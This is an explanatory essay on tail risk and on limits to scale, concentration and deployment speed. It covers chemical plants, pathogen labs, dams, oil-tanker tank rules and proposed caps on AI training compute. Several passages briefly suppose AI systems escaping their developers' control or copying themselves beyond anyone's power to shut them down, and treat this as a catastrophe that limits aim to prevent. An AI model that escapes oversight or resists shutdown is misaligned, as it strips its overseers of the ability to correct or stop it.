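# Limits on scale, concentration and deployment speed as a way to reduce catastrophic risk

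## What tail risk is and how a limit could reduce it

Tail risk is the probability of very large, rare losses, as distinct from the average loss. The name comes from the shape of a probability distribution, where most outcomes are near the middle and the extreme ones are in the thin tail. Examples include a dam burst that drowns a town and a banking collapse. Any one technology has produced few or no such events, so its record is a poor guide to how likely they are.

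Governments have long tried to lower tail risk by limiting risky activities. They restrict how much explosive can be stored in one place, cap how much a bank may lend to a single borrower, and require small trials of a new drug before the public can buy it. Researchers and some policymakers now discuss comparable limits for artificial intelligence (AI). Supporters expect these limits to make catastrophes less likely, while opponents expect them mainly to delay the benefits. Each side can be right about a different limit, because a limit's effect depends on how the harm would happen.

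### Terms

The usual measure of a tail is the exceedance probability, the chance that the loss in a given period is larger than a stated size. For example, the "100-year earthquake" in building codes is the size of shock that has a 1% chance of occurring in any year. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, uses this measure to show how much a tail can matter to a decision. A planner who prepares for the 100-year earthquake might forbid building within 100 metres of a fault, then repeat the analysis for shocks with a yearly chance of 0.1%, 0.01% and so on. Often the distance hardly changes, and the tail is irrelevant to the decision. Sometimes the distance changes and then levels off. In the worst case it rises to 200 metres, then 400, then 1,000, and never levels off, so no best policy exists. Nordhaus calls this strong tail dominance.

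A hazard is the chance per month that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Small hazards add up over time. At a hazard of 0.1% a month, the chance of a catastrophe within ten years is 11%. Some of the hazard may come from the existence of a dangerous system (state hazard) and some from each advance to an untested level of capability (step hazard), and this distinction matters for limits on speed.

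A scale cap limits the size of one unit, such as a chemical store, a reactor or an AI training run. A concentration cap limits the share of a market, an input or a capability that one organisation or system may hold. A speed limit restricts how fast a technology may advance or spread.

Proposals for AI mostly concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Developers train these models by adjusting billions of internal numbers using vast amounts of data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) this takes. Deployment comes afterwards, when the developer starts using the model or makes it available to customers. A scale cap would usually apply to training, whereas a speed limit could apply to training or deployment.

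People often describe reporting thresholds as limits, even though they don't cap anything. The European Union's AI Act, for example, sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP of training compute. A developer whose model exceeds it takes on duties such as notification and testing, but the Act forbids no training run for being too large. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) observe in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* that training compute has become the common first measure for identifying models that need closer oversight. The United States also used it in Executive Order 14110, until the order was rescinded in January 2025. A reporting threshold can lower tail risk only if someone acts on the information.

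Some thresholds fall between a fixed cap and a reporting requirement. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define the points at which a model's risks would become intolerable without adequate safeguards. Such a point works as a conditional cap if a company that reaches it stops until it has the safeguards, but only as a reporting threshold if the company writes a report and carries on.

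### One large plant or ten small ones

Suppose a country needs a chemical that is dangerous to make. It can build one large plant that destroys 100 units of value if it fails, or ten small plants that destroy 10 each. Every plant has a 1% chance of failing each year. The expected loss is 1 unit a year either way, because 1% of 100 is 1 and ten times 1% of 10 is also 1. A planner who looks only at expected loss has no reason to prefer either option.

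The chance of losing 50 units or more in a year is 1% with the one large plant, because a single failure is enough. For the ten small plants to lose that much, at least five must fail in the same year. If they fail independently, the chance of that is the sum of C(10,k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(10−k) for k from 5 to 10, where C(10,k) is the number of ways to choose k plants out of ten. The sum is about 2.4 in 100 million. The scale cap therefore cuts the exceedance probability at 50 units by a factor of about 400,000 without changing the average loss.

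Nearly all of that gain depends on the plants failing independently. Ten plants of the same design may share a faulty valve, a maintenance contractor or a flood plain. The IAEA, the international agency for nuclear energy, defines common-cause failures as multiple failures of components from shared root causes. Engineers commonly estimate their effect with the beta-factor model, in which a fraction β of each unit's failure probability comes from a cause that makes every unit fail at once. If β is one tenth, a shared cause destroys all ten plants with probability 0.1% a year, and each plant also fails on its own with probability 0.9%. The chance of losing 50 or more is then about 0.1%, a reduction by a factor of ten instead of 400,000.

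| Chance per year of losing at least | One plant of 100 | Ten plants of 10, independent | Ten plants of 10, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 units | 1% | 9.6% | 8.7% |
| 20 units | 1% | 0.43% | 0.45% |
| 50 units | 1% | 2.4 in 100 million | 0.1% |
| 100 units | 1% | 1 in 10^20 | 0.1% |

Further splitting would not help, because a hundred plants of 1 unit each, with the same β, would still all be lost together with probability 0.1% a year. To lower that probability, the country has to reduce β by using different designs, suppliers and crews. It also has to know what β is, which is difficult because joint failures are too rare to count. Under IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related control systems, engineers estimate β by scoring a checklist about design and operation, so estimates of the far tail rest largely on expert judgement.

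The top row of the table shows a drawback of the small plants. One of them will fail about once a decade, whereas the large plant would have failed about once a century. Ten small operators may also be less careful than one big one, and if their failure rate doubles to 2%, the expected loss doubles too. Even then, if failures are independent, the chance of losing 50 units or more stays below one in a million. A country that fears the large loss above all might accept more frequent failures and a higher expected loss to avoid it.

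In the plant example so far, damage has been proportional to the size of the plant, but damage often grows faster than size. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) point out in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* that a fall from ten metres injures a person more than ten times as badly as a fall from one metre, and that one big stone does more harm than pebbles of the same total weight. If damage grew with the square of the amount released, the large plant would have an expected loss of 100 a year and the ten small plants would have an expected loss of 10 in total. A scale cap would then lower the average loss as well as the tail risk.

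### When one failure is enough

Dividing work among more units can make a catastrophe more likely if the units are laboratories that hold a contagious pathogen, rather than plants. One escape can start an epidemic, and a second adds little to it. If each laboratory has a 1% yearly chance of an escape, the yearly chance of an epidemic is 1% with one laboratory and 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6%, with ten. To bring the chance back to 1%, each of the ten laboratories would have to reduce its own chance of an escape to about 0.1%.

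Correlation also has the opposite effect here. With β at one tenth, the chance of at least one escape falls slightly, to 8.7%, and if the ten laboratories could only fail together it would be 1% again. Shared weaknesses are harmful when losses add up, but when a single failure does all the damage, they reduce the number of years in which a failure occurs.

A scale cap can still help with such harms if it keeps each unit too small to be dangerous. Ten laboratories restricted to harmless strains cannot start an epidemic, no matter how badly they are run. The same would hold for AI if models below some size were too weak to escape their developers' control or to help anyone build a weapon. Whether a given cap achieves this is an empirical question, and a cap set slightly too high could leave the world with many dangerous systems instead of a few.

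In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) base much of their case about malicious use on the one-failure pattern, in which a single failure is enough to cause a catastrophe. They cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and access to create new pathogens, and they treat the chance of an engineered pandemic as proportional to the number of people with the skills and access. As an illustration, if each of those people had a one-in-a-million chance per year of releasing something that spreads worldwide, the chance of at least one such release would be about 3% a year. If AI assistance raised the number of capable people tenfold, it would be about 26%. In their account, the pattern does not require malice. If several research groups each decide whether to publish a model with biological skills, the least cautious group's decision determines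 whether one is published.

This argument rests on the structure of the problem, and no one has measured how likely each person is to cause a pandemic. Most of the 30,000 presumably have no wish to cause one, and newcomers to the field may be more or less inclined to do so than they are. But it is hard to dispute that risk rises with the number of people, as long as one success is enough and each extra person adds some independent risk.

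The effect of a limit thus depends on whether harms add up or one failure is enough to cause a very large loss. A concentration cap that spreads a capability across more organisations lowers the chance of such a loss in the plant case and raises it in the laboratory case. AI can produce both patterns. Harm from a chatbot's bad medical advice adds up patient by patient, while one failure is enough if an AI system copies itself beyond anyone's power to shut it down.

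### Why averages mislead

In the plant example, the average could be calculated correctly, but it didn't show the difference between the two tails. When losses are heavy-tailed, even calculating the average becomes unreliable. A distribution has a heavy tail, or fat tail, when the probability of extreme outcomes falls slowly as their size grows. Definitions vary, and Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, requires the tail probability to approach zero more slowly than exponentially. The standard example is the power law, where the chance of a loss larger than x falls in proportion to x^(−α) for some fixed number α.

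Taleb and colleagues illustrate the difference with body weight and wealth. No person weighs as much as ten average adults, so adding one person to a crowd never changes its average weight by much. But one rich person can own more than the poorest two billion people combined. When losses are distributed like wealth, the largest event can cause more damage than all the others combined.

If an activity causes one loss a year, and the losses follow a power law with α = 1.2 and a minimum of 1 unit, the true average loss is 6 units. A loss above 1,000 units occurs about once in 4,000 years, but these losses account for a quarter of the average. There is about a 78% chance that a thousand-year record would contain none of them, and the average in such a record would probably be well below 6. People relying on it would conclude in good faith that the activity was safer than it is. For the same reason,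 a limit can be worth more than its rare use suggests. A limit that held every loss to at most 1,000 units would take effect about once in 4,000 years but reduce the expected loss by a fifth. If α were 1 or less, the true average would be infinite, and the recorded average would not converge to a finite value however long the record.

Similarly, Quiggin (2018), in *why extremely unlikely climate events matter*, attributes around half or more of the expected welfare loss from climate change to outcomes with a probability of 0 to 5%, which the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change calls "extremely unlikely". He notes that most of the dangers people insure against, such as car crashes, are also extremely unlikely by that standard.

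### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Weitzman took this reasoning to its extreme. He asked how much consumption a society should give up today to guarantee one extra unit in the far future, given that climate change might make that future very poor. Let C be future consumption, with today's level set at 1. Economists often assume that an extra unit is worth C^(−η), where η measures aversion to risk. With η = 2, an extra unit is worth four times as much to a society half as rich. The amount to give up today is then the average of C^(−η) over all possible futures, discounted for time.

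If y is the logarithm of C, the value of an extra unit is e^(−ηy), which grows exponentially as y falls towards ruin. If y follows a bell curve with a known spread, very low values of y are so improbable that the average value of an extra unit is finite. But people have to infer the spread from n past observations and from prior beliefs, whose strength Weitzman denotes by k. Allowing for all the spreads consistent with the evidence turns the bell curve into a Student-t distribution. The two curves look almost alike in the middle, but the tail of the Student-t falls only as a power of y, with exponent n + k. An exponential outgrows any power, so the average is infinite, and it remains infinite for any finite number of observations.

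To avoid an infinite price, which would be useless as advice, Weitzman set a floor on consumption, below which society dies, and tied it to the value that people place on survival. If η is 2 and that value is 100 times yearly consumption, the floor is about 1% of today's consumption; at 1,000 times, it is about 0.1%. The dismal theorem is that the price of a certain unit of future consumption rises without bound as the value of survival rises. Any finite price therefore depends on a value of survival that nobody knows how to set. Weitzman accepted one way around this problem, which is solid prior knowledge that total damage cannot exceed some amount. A scale cap would provide that knowledge, but only if people could not evade it.

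The main objection to Weitzman's theorem is that it treats ruin as infinitely bad. Nordhaus imagines that humanity could pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid that might hit the Earth. Under Weitzman's utility function, people should pay even if the chance of impact were 10^(−1,000,000). No society behaves like that, and it is hard to see why one should. If extreme poverty is treated as extremely bad instead of infinitely bad, the infinite price disappears, and with some assumptions a thin tail can even justify more spending than a fat one. Nordhaus also noticed that the theorem doesn't identify a policy that would help. If no available measure can stop the worst asteroids, the danger they pose gives no reason to choose one measure over another. This second point matters more for limits on technology, because the risk of catastrophe justifies a limit only if the limit reduces the chance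 or severity of that catastrophe.

Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, reviewed the objections to the theorem and added a policy to the model. The probability of warming T falls off as T^(−g), where g can rise as society spends more on cutting emissions, and consumption falls as T^(−γ). Expected welfare is finite only if g exceeds 1 + γ(η − 1). With g and γ both equal to 2, a plausible pair for climate models of the time, η must be below 1.5, which is quite moderate risk aversion. The theorem therefore still holds when a policy is included, at least if the policy cannot guarantee a safe outcome. Millner judged the objection to the utility function to be the only robust one. It leaves people to decide how bad a catastrophe is, which mathematics cannot settle.

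Replying to critics, Weitzman (2011) defended his basic ideas more firmly than his particular formulas. The central question is how fast probability falls compared with how fast damage rises as outcomes get worse. Nordhaus (2011), in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, agreed that tail events need careful attention but found no universal rule for when cost-benefit analysis fails. Someone proposing a limit therefore has to make this comparison for the technology in question, because a fat tail alone does not settle the argument.

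### Taleb's precautionary argument

Taleb and colleagues reached a stricter conclusion about ruin, a loss from which there is no recovery, such as a gambler losing everything or a species going extinct. If an activity carries a one-in-ten-thousand chance of ruin each time, the chance of ruin is 63% after 10,000 repetitions and 99% after about 46,000. Each risk looks acceptable on its own, but always accepting it eventually leads to ruin. They also argue that because ruin lasts forever, it does infinite harm, which no finite benefit can outweigh. They would therefore allow an activity that could cause ruin only if its proposer proves to near-certainty that it is safe.

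They confine the rule to harms that are both fat-tailed and able to spread through a whole system. They would not apply it to nuclear power in small amounts, because a reactor accident is local and researchers have studied the dangers at length, but they would apply it to nuclear power in large amounts. They would apply it to genetically modified crops at any scale because, in their view, the plants can breed and spread beyond control. For other exposures, they recommend dividing risk equally among many sources, so that no single mistake brings down the whole. They say this works best when the sources are uncorrelated, and that total exposure has to shrink when the sources are correlated, as with the ten plants that share a flaw.

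Nordhaus's asteroid objection to Weitzman's utility function applies equally to treating ruin as an infinite harm. Refusing a technology also carries some chance of ruin, since the technology might have stopped a plague, so the expected harm is infinite either way and the calculation can't rank the two choices. Taleb and colleagues partly anticipate this problem by treating some risks as practically zero because the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations. Their argument then depends on which risks count as genuine, and their own example of genetically modified crops is open to challenge. David Ropeik, who writes on the perception of risk, found the argument sensible in the abstract but objected, in the Genetic Literacy Project's *David Ropeik views Nassim Taleb’s odd views on GMOs*, that none of the studies cited against modified crops pointed to ruin as the paper defines it.

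David Burnham and Taleb's co-author Rupert Read answer critics of the principle in *Risky Business*. They argue that ordinary evidence seldom includes catastrophes, so their absence from it proves little. They add that precaution need not stifle innovation, since it can also call for research or for replacing a dangerous technology with a safer one. The point about evidence is sound, but it applies equally to every imaginable catastrophe and so cannot show which to guard against. The original paper's question about structure, whether harm stays where it starts or spreads, is more useful. People can often answer it without knowing any probabilities.

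Another weakness in the arithmetic of ruin is that it assumes the danger stays the same each time. If the chance of ruin starts at one in 10,000 and halves with every repetition, the total never exceeds one in 5,000, however long the activity goes on. Much of the case for speed limits therefore depends on whether people learn fast enough to reduce the danger as they repeat the activity.

### How to judge a limit

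A limit can lower tail risk by capping the largest possible loss. For harms that add up across units, this works only if the units are separate, because an explosion in one of ten adjacent explosive stores can set off the rest. If one failure is enough to cause the harm, the limit must be below the size at which a unit becomes dangerous.

A limit can also make failures less correlated. Breaking up a company does little to reduce correlation if its successors all buy the same component or run the same software. Lower correlation also doesn't help when a single failure is enough to cause a catastrophe, so whether diversity is a benefit depends on the type of harm.

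A limit can also reduce risk by causing a delay, if somebody uses the time to lower the hazard. The earlier hazard of 0.1% a month gives an 11% chance of catastrophe over ten years. If researchers halve the hazard during a two-year delay, the chance over the ten years after the delay falls to about 6%. If nobody does anything during the delay, that chance is still 11%, and the benefits also come two years later.

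These gains must be weighed against the harm a limit can do, such as lost output, deaths that an earlier cure would have prevented, or more frequent small accidents. Suppose a limit lowers the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 0.9% and causes 1 unit of harm a year. On average, it prevents more harm than it causes only if the catastrophe would do more than 1,000 units of harm. A less harmful limit, or one that cut the chance by half, would be justified even if the catastrophe were much smaller.

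## What size limits did in other technologies

Two scholars made the general case for keeping dangerous installations small. Charles Perrow, an American sociologist, thought some accidents were unavoidable, so society should limit how much each one could destroy. David Collingridge, who studied technology policy in Britain, worried that large units take so long to build that people are deeply committed to a mistake before they discover it. Critics found serious gaps in both arguments. Governments have also tried size limits. The history of one, a 1971 limit on the size of tanks in oil tankers, shows which losses such a limit can reduce and which it does not affect.

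### Perrow's case for smaller targets

Perrow formed his theory of "normal accidents" after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where operators misunderstood a small local fault and it quickly grew into a crisis. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) explain in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that the theory concerns technologies that are both interactively complex, meaning their parts affect one another in ways nobody can fully foresee, and tightly coupled, meaning one failure leads to the next before people can step in. Operators of such a plant lack the time and the understanding to contain a local fault, so one will eventually spread.

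Adding safety equipment may not help, because every extra device interacts with the rest of the system in new ways and can make people overconfident. Managers launched the space shuttle Challenger in cold weather in 1986 partly because each joint in its booster rockets had a second rubber seal behind the first. But the second seal was not an independent backup, because the failure of one seal led to the failure of the other.

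Organisations that cannot prevent every disaster can still reduce the damage each one does. Perrow (2007) called this shrinking the targets in *The Next Catastrophe*. According to a review in American Scientist, he blamed America's vulnerability on concentrations of energy (dams, and substances that explode, burn or poison), of people living near them, and of economic and political power. One of his examples is chlorine, which travels through American cities every day in ninety-ton railway tank cars. He estimated that a release could endanger up to seven million people. A smaller car would put fewer people at risk, whether a tornado, a worn valve or a bomb caused the release.

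Charles Perrow did not think companies would shrink the targets by themselves. In The Montreal Review's *Normal Accidents Living with High Risk Technologies*, he wrote that some regional railways in the United States had been safer and more efficient than the national ones, but that the giant railway companies bought them and neglected their innovations.

His remedy was to decentralise, diversify and build in redundancy. If the spare capacity is in a separate place, this is compatible with his earlier warning that redundancy causes accidents. A second chemical works in another town adds little complexity to the first, unlike a second valve on the same pipe.

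### The high-reliability reply

The best-known reply to Perrow came from researchers who studied organisations that did dangerous work and had good safety records. Roberts, Todd La Porte and Gene Rochlin began this research at Berkeley in the mid-1980s, according to Roberts's *Advancing Organizational Reliability*. They studied aircraft carriers and American air traffic control, among others, and found that these organisations put safety first, paid attention to small problems and let experienced front-line staff depart from the rules in a crisis. If good management can make a large, complicated operation safe, a scale cap gives up the advantages of size for very little added safety.

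Leveson and colleagues doubt that these examples show this. They think air traffic control is safe because engineers designed it to be loosely coupled. The engineers divided the airspace into sectors that barely interact, limited the ways aircraft can pass between them, and kept aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake in time. Aircraft carriers, at least in the peacetime conditions that the Berkeley group observed, could delay or divert aircraft when something went wrong. The separation between aircraft is a kind of limit, and it means that fewer aircraft can use the same airspace.

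The same paper criticizes Perrow just as strongly. He put nuclear weapons, aircraft and military early-warning systems in the most dangerous corner of his chart, and manufacturing in a safe one. Yet commercial aviation has a remarkably low accident rate, no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident, and oil refineries and chemical plants, which count as manufacturing, have many accidents. Perrow conceded in a footnote that he might have inferred the complexity of some industries from how often they had accidents, which would make the theory circular. He also treated all plants in an industry as alike, although engineers can choose how tightly to couple a design.

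These objections are strong where accidents happen often enough for us to measure their rate. Airlines make so many flights that we can be sure their accident rate is low. The record of nuclear weapons is much weaker evidence of safety. If the yearly chance of an accidental detonation had been 2%, the world would still have had a 30% chance of getting through 60 years without one. Leveson and colleagues make a similar point about the many near-misses that the political scientist Scott Sagan collected, which readers can take as evidence of either good defences or good luck.

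The high-reliability findings may also not apply widely. Bourrier (2011) points out that the original researchers decided in advance which organisations qualified, and that the label was for those working under a strict requirement never to fail. Most firms that handle dangerous materials have no such requirement, so the success of an aircraft carrier's crew is weak evidence of how an average chemical company would manage a very large store.

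Most of this criticism doesn't affect Perrow's case for smaller targets, because that case doesn't depend on his theory of why accidents happen. A tank that holds less chlorine releases less, whatever causes the release. But the criticism does affect which things are worth shrinking. A bakery and a refinery both transform materials, and both can use complicated processes, but only the refinery contains enough energy to destroy a neighbourhood. Leveson and colleagues would start from the hazard, meaning the release of energy or poison that people want to avoid, and anyone designing a scale cap should do the same.

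### Collingridge and learning from mistakes

Collingridge is best known for the dilemma of control. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, changing it is slow and expensive. In *The Management of Scale* (1992) he applied this idea to size. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, list his signs of an inflexible technology: long lead times, large units, high capital costs and a need for specialised infrastructure. Collingridge found these signs in system-built tower blocks, nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the space shuttle.

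Suppose a country orders the same amount of generating capacity every year, and its chosen design has a flaw that appears after five years of operation. If each plant takes ten years to build, the country will have placed 15 years of orders before anyone notices the flaw, compared with six years of orders if it chooses smaller plants that each take one year to build. The smaller plants reduce how much flawed capacity the country orders, but the flaw still takes five years of operation to appear.

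Large units can also hide forecasting errors. Collingridge described a "hedging circle" in energy planning, in which planners forecast generous growth in demand and build big power stations to be on the safe side. Consumers then get used to plentiful electricity, so the forecast seems to have been right. He preferred systems of many small units because they leave more options open, though he accepted that society would lose some economies of scale.

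*Big Is Fragile* (Ansar, Flyvbjerg and colleagues, 2017) offers some evidence on whether builders of large units learn. It compares the planned and actual costs of 245 large dams built between 1934 and 2007 in 65 countries. The dams took 8.6 years to build on average, and three in four went over budget. The average overrun was 96%, far above the median of 27%, because one dam in ten cost more than three times its estimate. Forecasts did not become more accurate over the period.

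This is what Collingridge would have expected, but it doesn't show that size was the reason, because every dam in the sample was large. Overruns averaged 11% in North America and 104% elsewhere, which suggests that local conditions mattered a great deal. The planners may also have had little interest in learning. Ansar and colleagues read World Bank business cases for dams and found that these mostly justified a choice already made. For the Guavio dam in Colombia, planners tested what would happen if costs rose by 15%, but the final cost was six times the estimate. All of these figures concern money, and a builder who forecasts costs badly can still build a safe dam.

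The Kariba dam, on the border between Zambia and Zimbabwe, fits Collingridge's worry about safety more closely. Builders finished the civil works in 1959, after four years, and the first phase kept to its budget. Over the following decades, water from the sluice gates deepened the pool below the dam from 10 metres to more than 80 and wore away rock towards the foundations, a problem that fast construction had not exposed any sooner. The dam risked collapse without repairs, so international lenders put up $295 million for work expected to take at least ten years.

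Critics of Collingridge have mostly questioned his politics. He wanted the groups affected by a technology to adjust it together, each with a veto, but Genus and Stirling note that he never explained how to decide who counts as affected, or how weaker groups would get their way against powerful ones. A more basic problem for tail risk is that trial and error works only if people survive the errors. A laboratory cannot safely learn from an escape that starts an epidemic. Collingridge's answer was to avoid decisions that people cannot take in small steps, which amounts to a ban on the most dangerous technologies.

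### The limit on oil-tanker tanks

On 18 March 1967 the tanker Torrey Canyon ran aground between the Isles of Scilly and Land's End. *International Maritime Conventions Volume III* gives the ship's cargo as 119,328 tons of crude oil. The ship later broke up, and the oil polluted beaches in England and France.

Four years later the members of IMCO, the United Nations shipping agency now called the International Maritime Organization, agreed to limit the size of tankers' cargo tanks. IMCO's *Resolution A.246(VII)* (1971) gives a reason similar to Perrow's: measures against collisions and groundings would never prevent every accident, and a large tanker with large tanks could cause serious pollution in a single accident.

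The members capped the amount of oil that a ship could lose through a hole of a standard size, rather than the size of the ship. For a collision, the designer assumes a hole up to 14.5 metres long that runs from the bottom of the hull upwards without limit and reaches inwards by a fifth of the ship's width or 11.5 metres, whichever is less. The designer tries this hole at every point along the hull and adds up the oil in the tanks it would open at the worst one. A similar calculation covers groundings. The result may not exceed 30,000 cubic metres or 400 × ∛DW, whichever is greater, where DW is the ship's deadweight, the weight in tonnes that it can carry. It may never exceed 40,000 cubic metres.

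Since the cube root of 421,875 is 75, the limit stays at 30,000 cubic metres for every ship up to about 422,000 tonnes. It reaches 40,000 only at a million tonnes, which is larger than any tanker ever built. The limit therefore restricts large ships the most. The shares in this table assume a full load of crude oil with a density of 0.86 tonnes per cubic metre.

| Deadweight (tonnes) | Limit on assumed spill (cubic metres) | Share of a full cargo |
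|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 30,000 | 52% |
| 100,000 | 30,000 | 26% |
| 250,000 | 30,000 | 10% |
| 500,000 | 31,700 | 5% |

Designers could comply by adding bulkheads, the walls that divide a ship into compartments, to make each tank smaller, or by protecting the central tanks with wide tanks along the sides. On a ship 50 metres wide, the assumed hole reached 10 metres inwards. If the side tanks were 5 metres wide, half the oil in a breached central tank counted towards the limit, and if they were 10 metres wide, none of it did. A double bottom similarly reduced the amount counted for groundings. Under separate limits on individual tanks, a central tank could hold at most 50,000 cubic metres and, on most ships, a side tank could hold at most 22,500.

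The agreement also let governments enforce the rule. A tanker had to carry a certificate, and a country with clear grounds to think that a ship broke the rule could refuse it entry to port after consulting the government that had registered it. An owner who registered a ship under a lenient flag could therefore still be prevented from unloading it there.

This limit physically restricts the loss, but only in the accidents it assumes. All the tanks are in one hull, so a ship that sinks or breaks in two can lose its whole cargo, as the Torrey Canyon did. The tanks are like the ten small plants in the chemical-plant example, with the hull as their common cause of failure. The limit should lower the exceedance probability at 30,000 cubic metres for ordinary collisions and groundings. It offers no protection against the loss of a whole ship, and because it didn't cap ship size, the largest possible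 spill could grow as ships did.

How much oil the limit has kept out of the sea is unknown, because nobody appears to have separated its effect from those of many other changes. According to a British government statement in Hansard (*intergovernmental maritime consultative*), the 1971 assembly that adopted the limit also made approved shipping lanes compulsory, which should have reduced collisions. The limit applied to new tankers ordered from 1972, so older ships with bigger tanks stayed in service. Later amendments, summarised by the University of Oregon, changed the tank rule again and required many older tankers to fit double sides and bottoms. American spill records are too incomplete to separate these effects. The National Research Council's *Double-Hull Tanker Legislation* (1998) found that they identified the ship in only about 10% of major casualties, and the committee could not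 establish whether older tankers polluted more, let alone whether tankers with larger tanks did.

### How double hulls changed the spill

Double hulls, a later safety measure, put a second skin inside the first so that a minor collision or grounding tears only the outer one. But according to the National Academies, the council's parent body, the committee found that some double-hull designs performed worse in extreme spills than older single-hull tankers, including ones built before the tank limit.

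The layout of the tanks explains this. Most larger tankers have three tanks side by side, which the National Research Council attributes to international rules on tank size and stability. Those rules left designers of smaller ships more freedom. According to the National Academies, about 60% of double-hull tankers under 160,000 tonnes had a single tank spanning the full width between the ballast spaces. This layout needs less steel, and the National Research Council reports that the savings were considerable in ships under 110,000 tonnes.

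Such a ship could comply with the 1971 limit. A tanker of 100,000 tonnes carries about 116,000 cubic metres of crude oil. Divided equally among seven tanks in a row, that is about 17,000 cubic metres per tank, far below the ceiling of 50,000 for a central tank. A bulkhead down the middle would halve the amount of oil exposed by any one hole. Without it, an accident that breaks through both hulls opens a tank spanning the full width of the ship.

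A wide tank can also make a ship unstable, because the oil in it can flow to one side. Of 19 double-hull designs that the committee analysed, four could become unstable during loading or unloading, and all four had single tanks spanning the ship's width. Several such incidents had already happened at terminals. Builders of these ships had accepted a larger extreme spill and a new kind of accident in exchange for better protection against small spills. A double-hull requirement combined with a stricter limit on tank size for mid-sized ships could have kept the protection without the larger spill.

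### When a size limit moves the hazard

Limiting the size of each tank rather than the size of the ship avoided a common side effect of scale caps, which is that more trips are needed to do the same work. If governments had forbidden tankers above 50,000 tonnes, owners would have needed 20 voyages to move the oil that four ships of 250,000 tonnes can carry. With the same chance of an accident on each voyage, there would have been five times as many accidents, though no ship could have spilled more than 50,000 tonnes. An extra bulkhead reduces the spill from a single hole without adding voyages, but it leaves the whole cargo in one hull.

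Storage limits on land involve the same trade-off. Suppose a water company uses 90 tons of chlorine a year, and a new rule prevents it from receiving or storing more than ten tons at a time. The company replaces one delivery by rail car with nine by lorry. As with the ten small plants, accidents become smaller but more frequent. People near the storage tank are safer, but people along the road face a new risk, which a count of the chlorine at the company's site would not include.

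Replacing the chlorine with something less poisonous would protect both groups. Leveson and colleagues think that removing a hazard, or making it much less likely, is more effective than adding backup equipment and usually cheaper. Perrow likewise wanted industry to reduce both the toxicity and the quantity of what it stores. A company facing a storage limit may switch to safer materials or just use more lorries, depending on which costs less.

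### Choosing what to limit

The tank rule limited a quantity that an inspector could calculate from a ship's drawings before anyone built the ship. That quantity was also closely related to the harm, since the oil that reaches the beach comes from breached tanks. Perrow's complexity and coupling may matter just as much to safety, but there is no agreed way to measure them, so a government could hardly set a maximum for either.

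Some quantities are easy to measure but make poor limits. The Vajont dam in northern Italy was more than 260 metres high. In 1963, a landslide into its reservoir sent a wave over the dam and onto the villages below, killing nearly 2,000 people. Engineers had known for three years that the slope was badly fractured, but they believed they could control its movement by raising the water carefully. A height limit would have made the dam smaller, but it would not have required anyone to stop filling a reservoir beneath an unstable mountain.

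Even a limit on a well-chosen quantity does little good if people can meet it in an equally harmful way. Owners of very large tankers had no easy way to meet the limit except with smaller or better protected tanks, either of which reduced the size of a spill. But owners of mid-sized tankers could meet it with one wide tank across the ship, and many did.

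## Caps on training compute and on model capability

An inspector can calculate training compute before training begins. The number of chips, multiplied by their speed and the time they will run, gives roughly the number of operations. Compute causes harm only indirectly, so a cap on it lowers tail risk if more compute makes models more capable and more capable models are more dangerous. The cap may fail to lower risk if developers find ways to make models more capable without more compute, or if models below the cap are already dangerous.

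### The proposed limits

One of the strictest proposals comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Smaller runs would need neither. It would separately ban the use of more than 10^23 FLOP for post-training, the later stage that turns a model that has learned to predict text into a useful assistant or problem-solver. People could keep using existing models.

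The ceiling is low by current standards. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, whose parameters anyone can download, took about four and five times as much compute, respectively. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and they think too high a limit would be disastrous. They also acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty.

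The draft also forbids keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, which are Nvidia AI chips, outside a monitored site. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each can perform about 10^15 operations a second. At half that speed, 16 of them would take about two weeks to complete a run of 10^22 FLOP and four years to complete one of 10^24. The owner of a small unregistered cluster could therefore carry out a run that needs approval, but would find it very hard to carry out a banned one.

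Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposed much higher limits in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He would cap training a model at 10^27 FLOP and running it at 10^20 operations a second, about the full speed of 100,000 H100s. He wants to prevent systems that combine great autonomy, generality and intelligence, but still allow AI tools that have only one or two of these qualities.

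In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin suggested that the world should be able to cut its available compute by 90 to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment, instead of capping it permanently. Large AI chips would need regular approval from several international bodies to keep running. The bodies would have to approve either every chip or none, so nobody could exempt a favoured company.

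These limits would affect current models very differently. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had each taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that many had taken far less. Aguirre's training cap would not have stopped any of these models, and even the United States' former reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have missed them.

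### More capability from the same training

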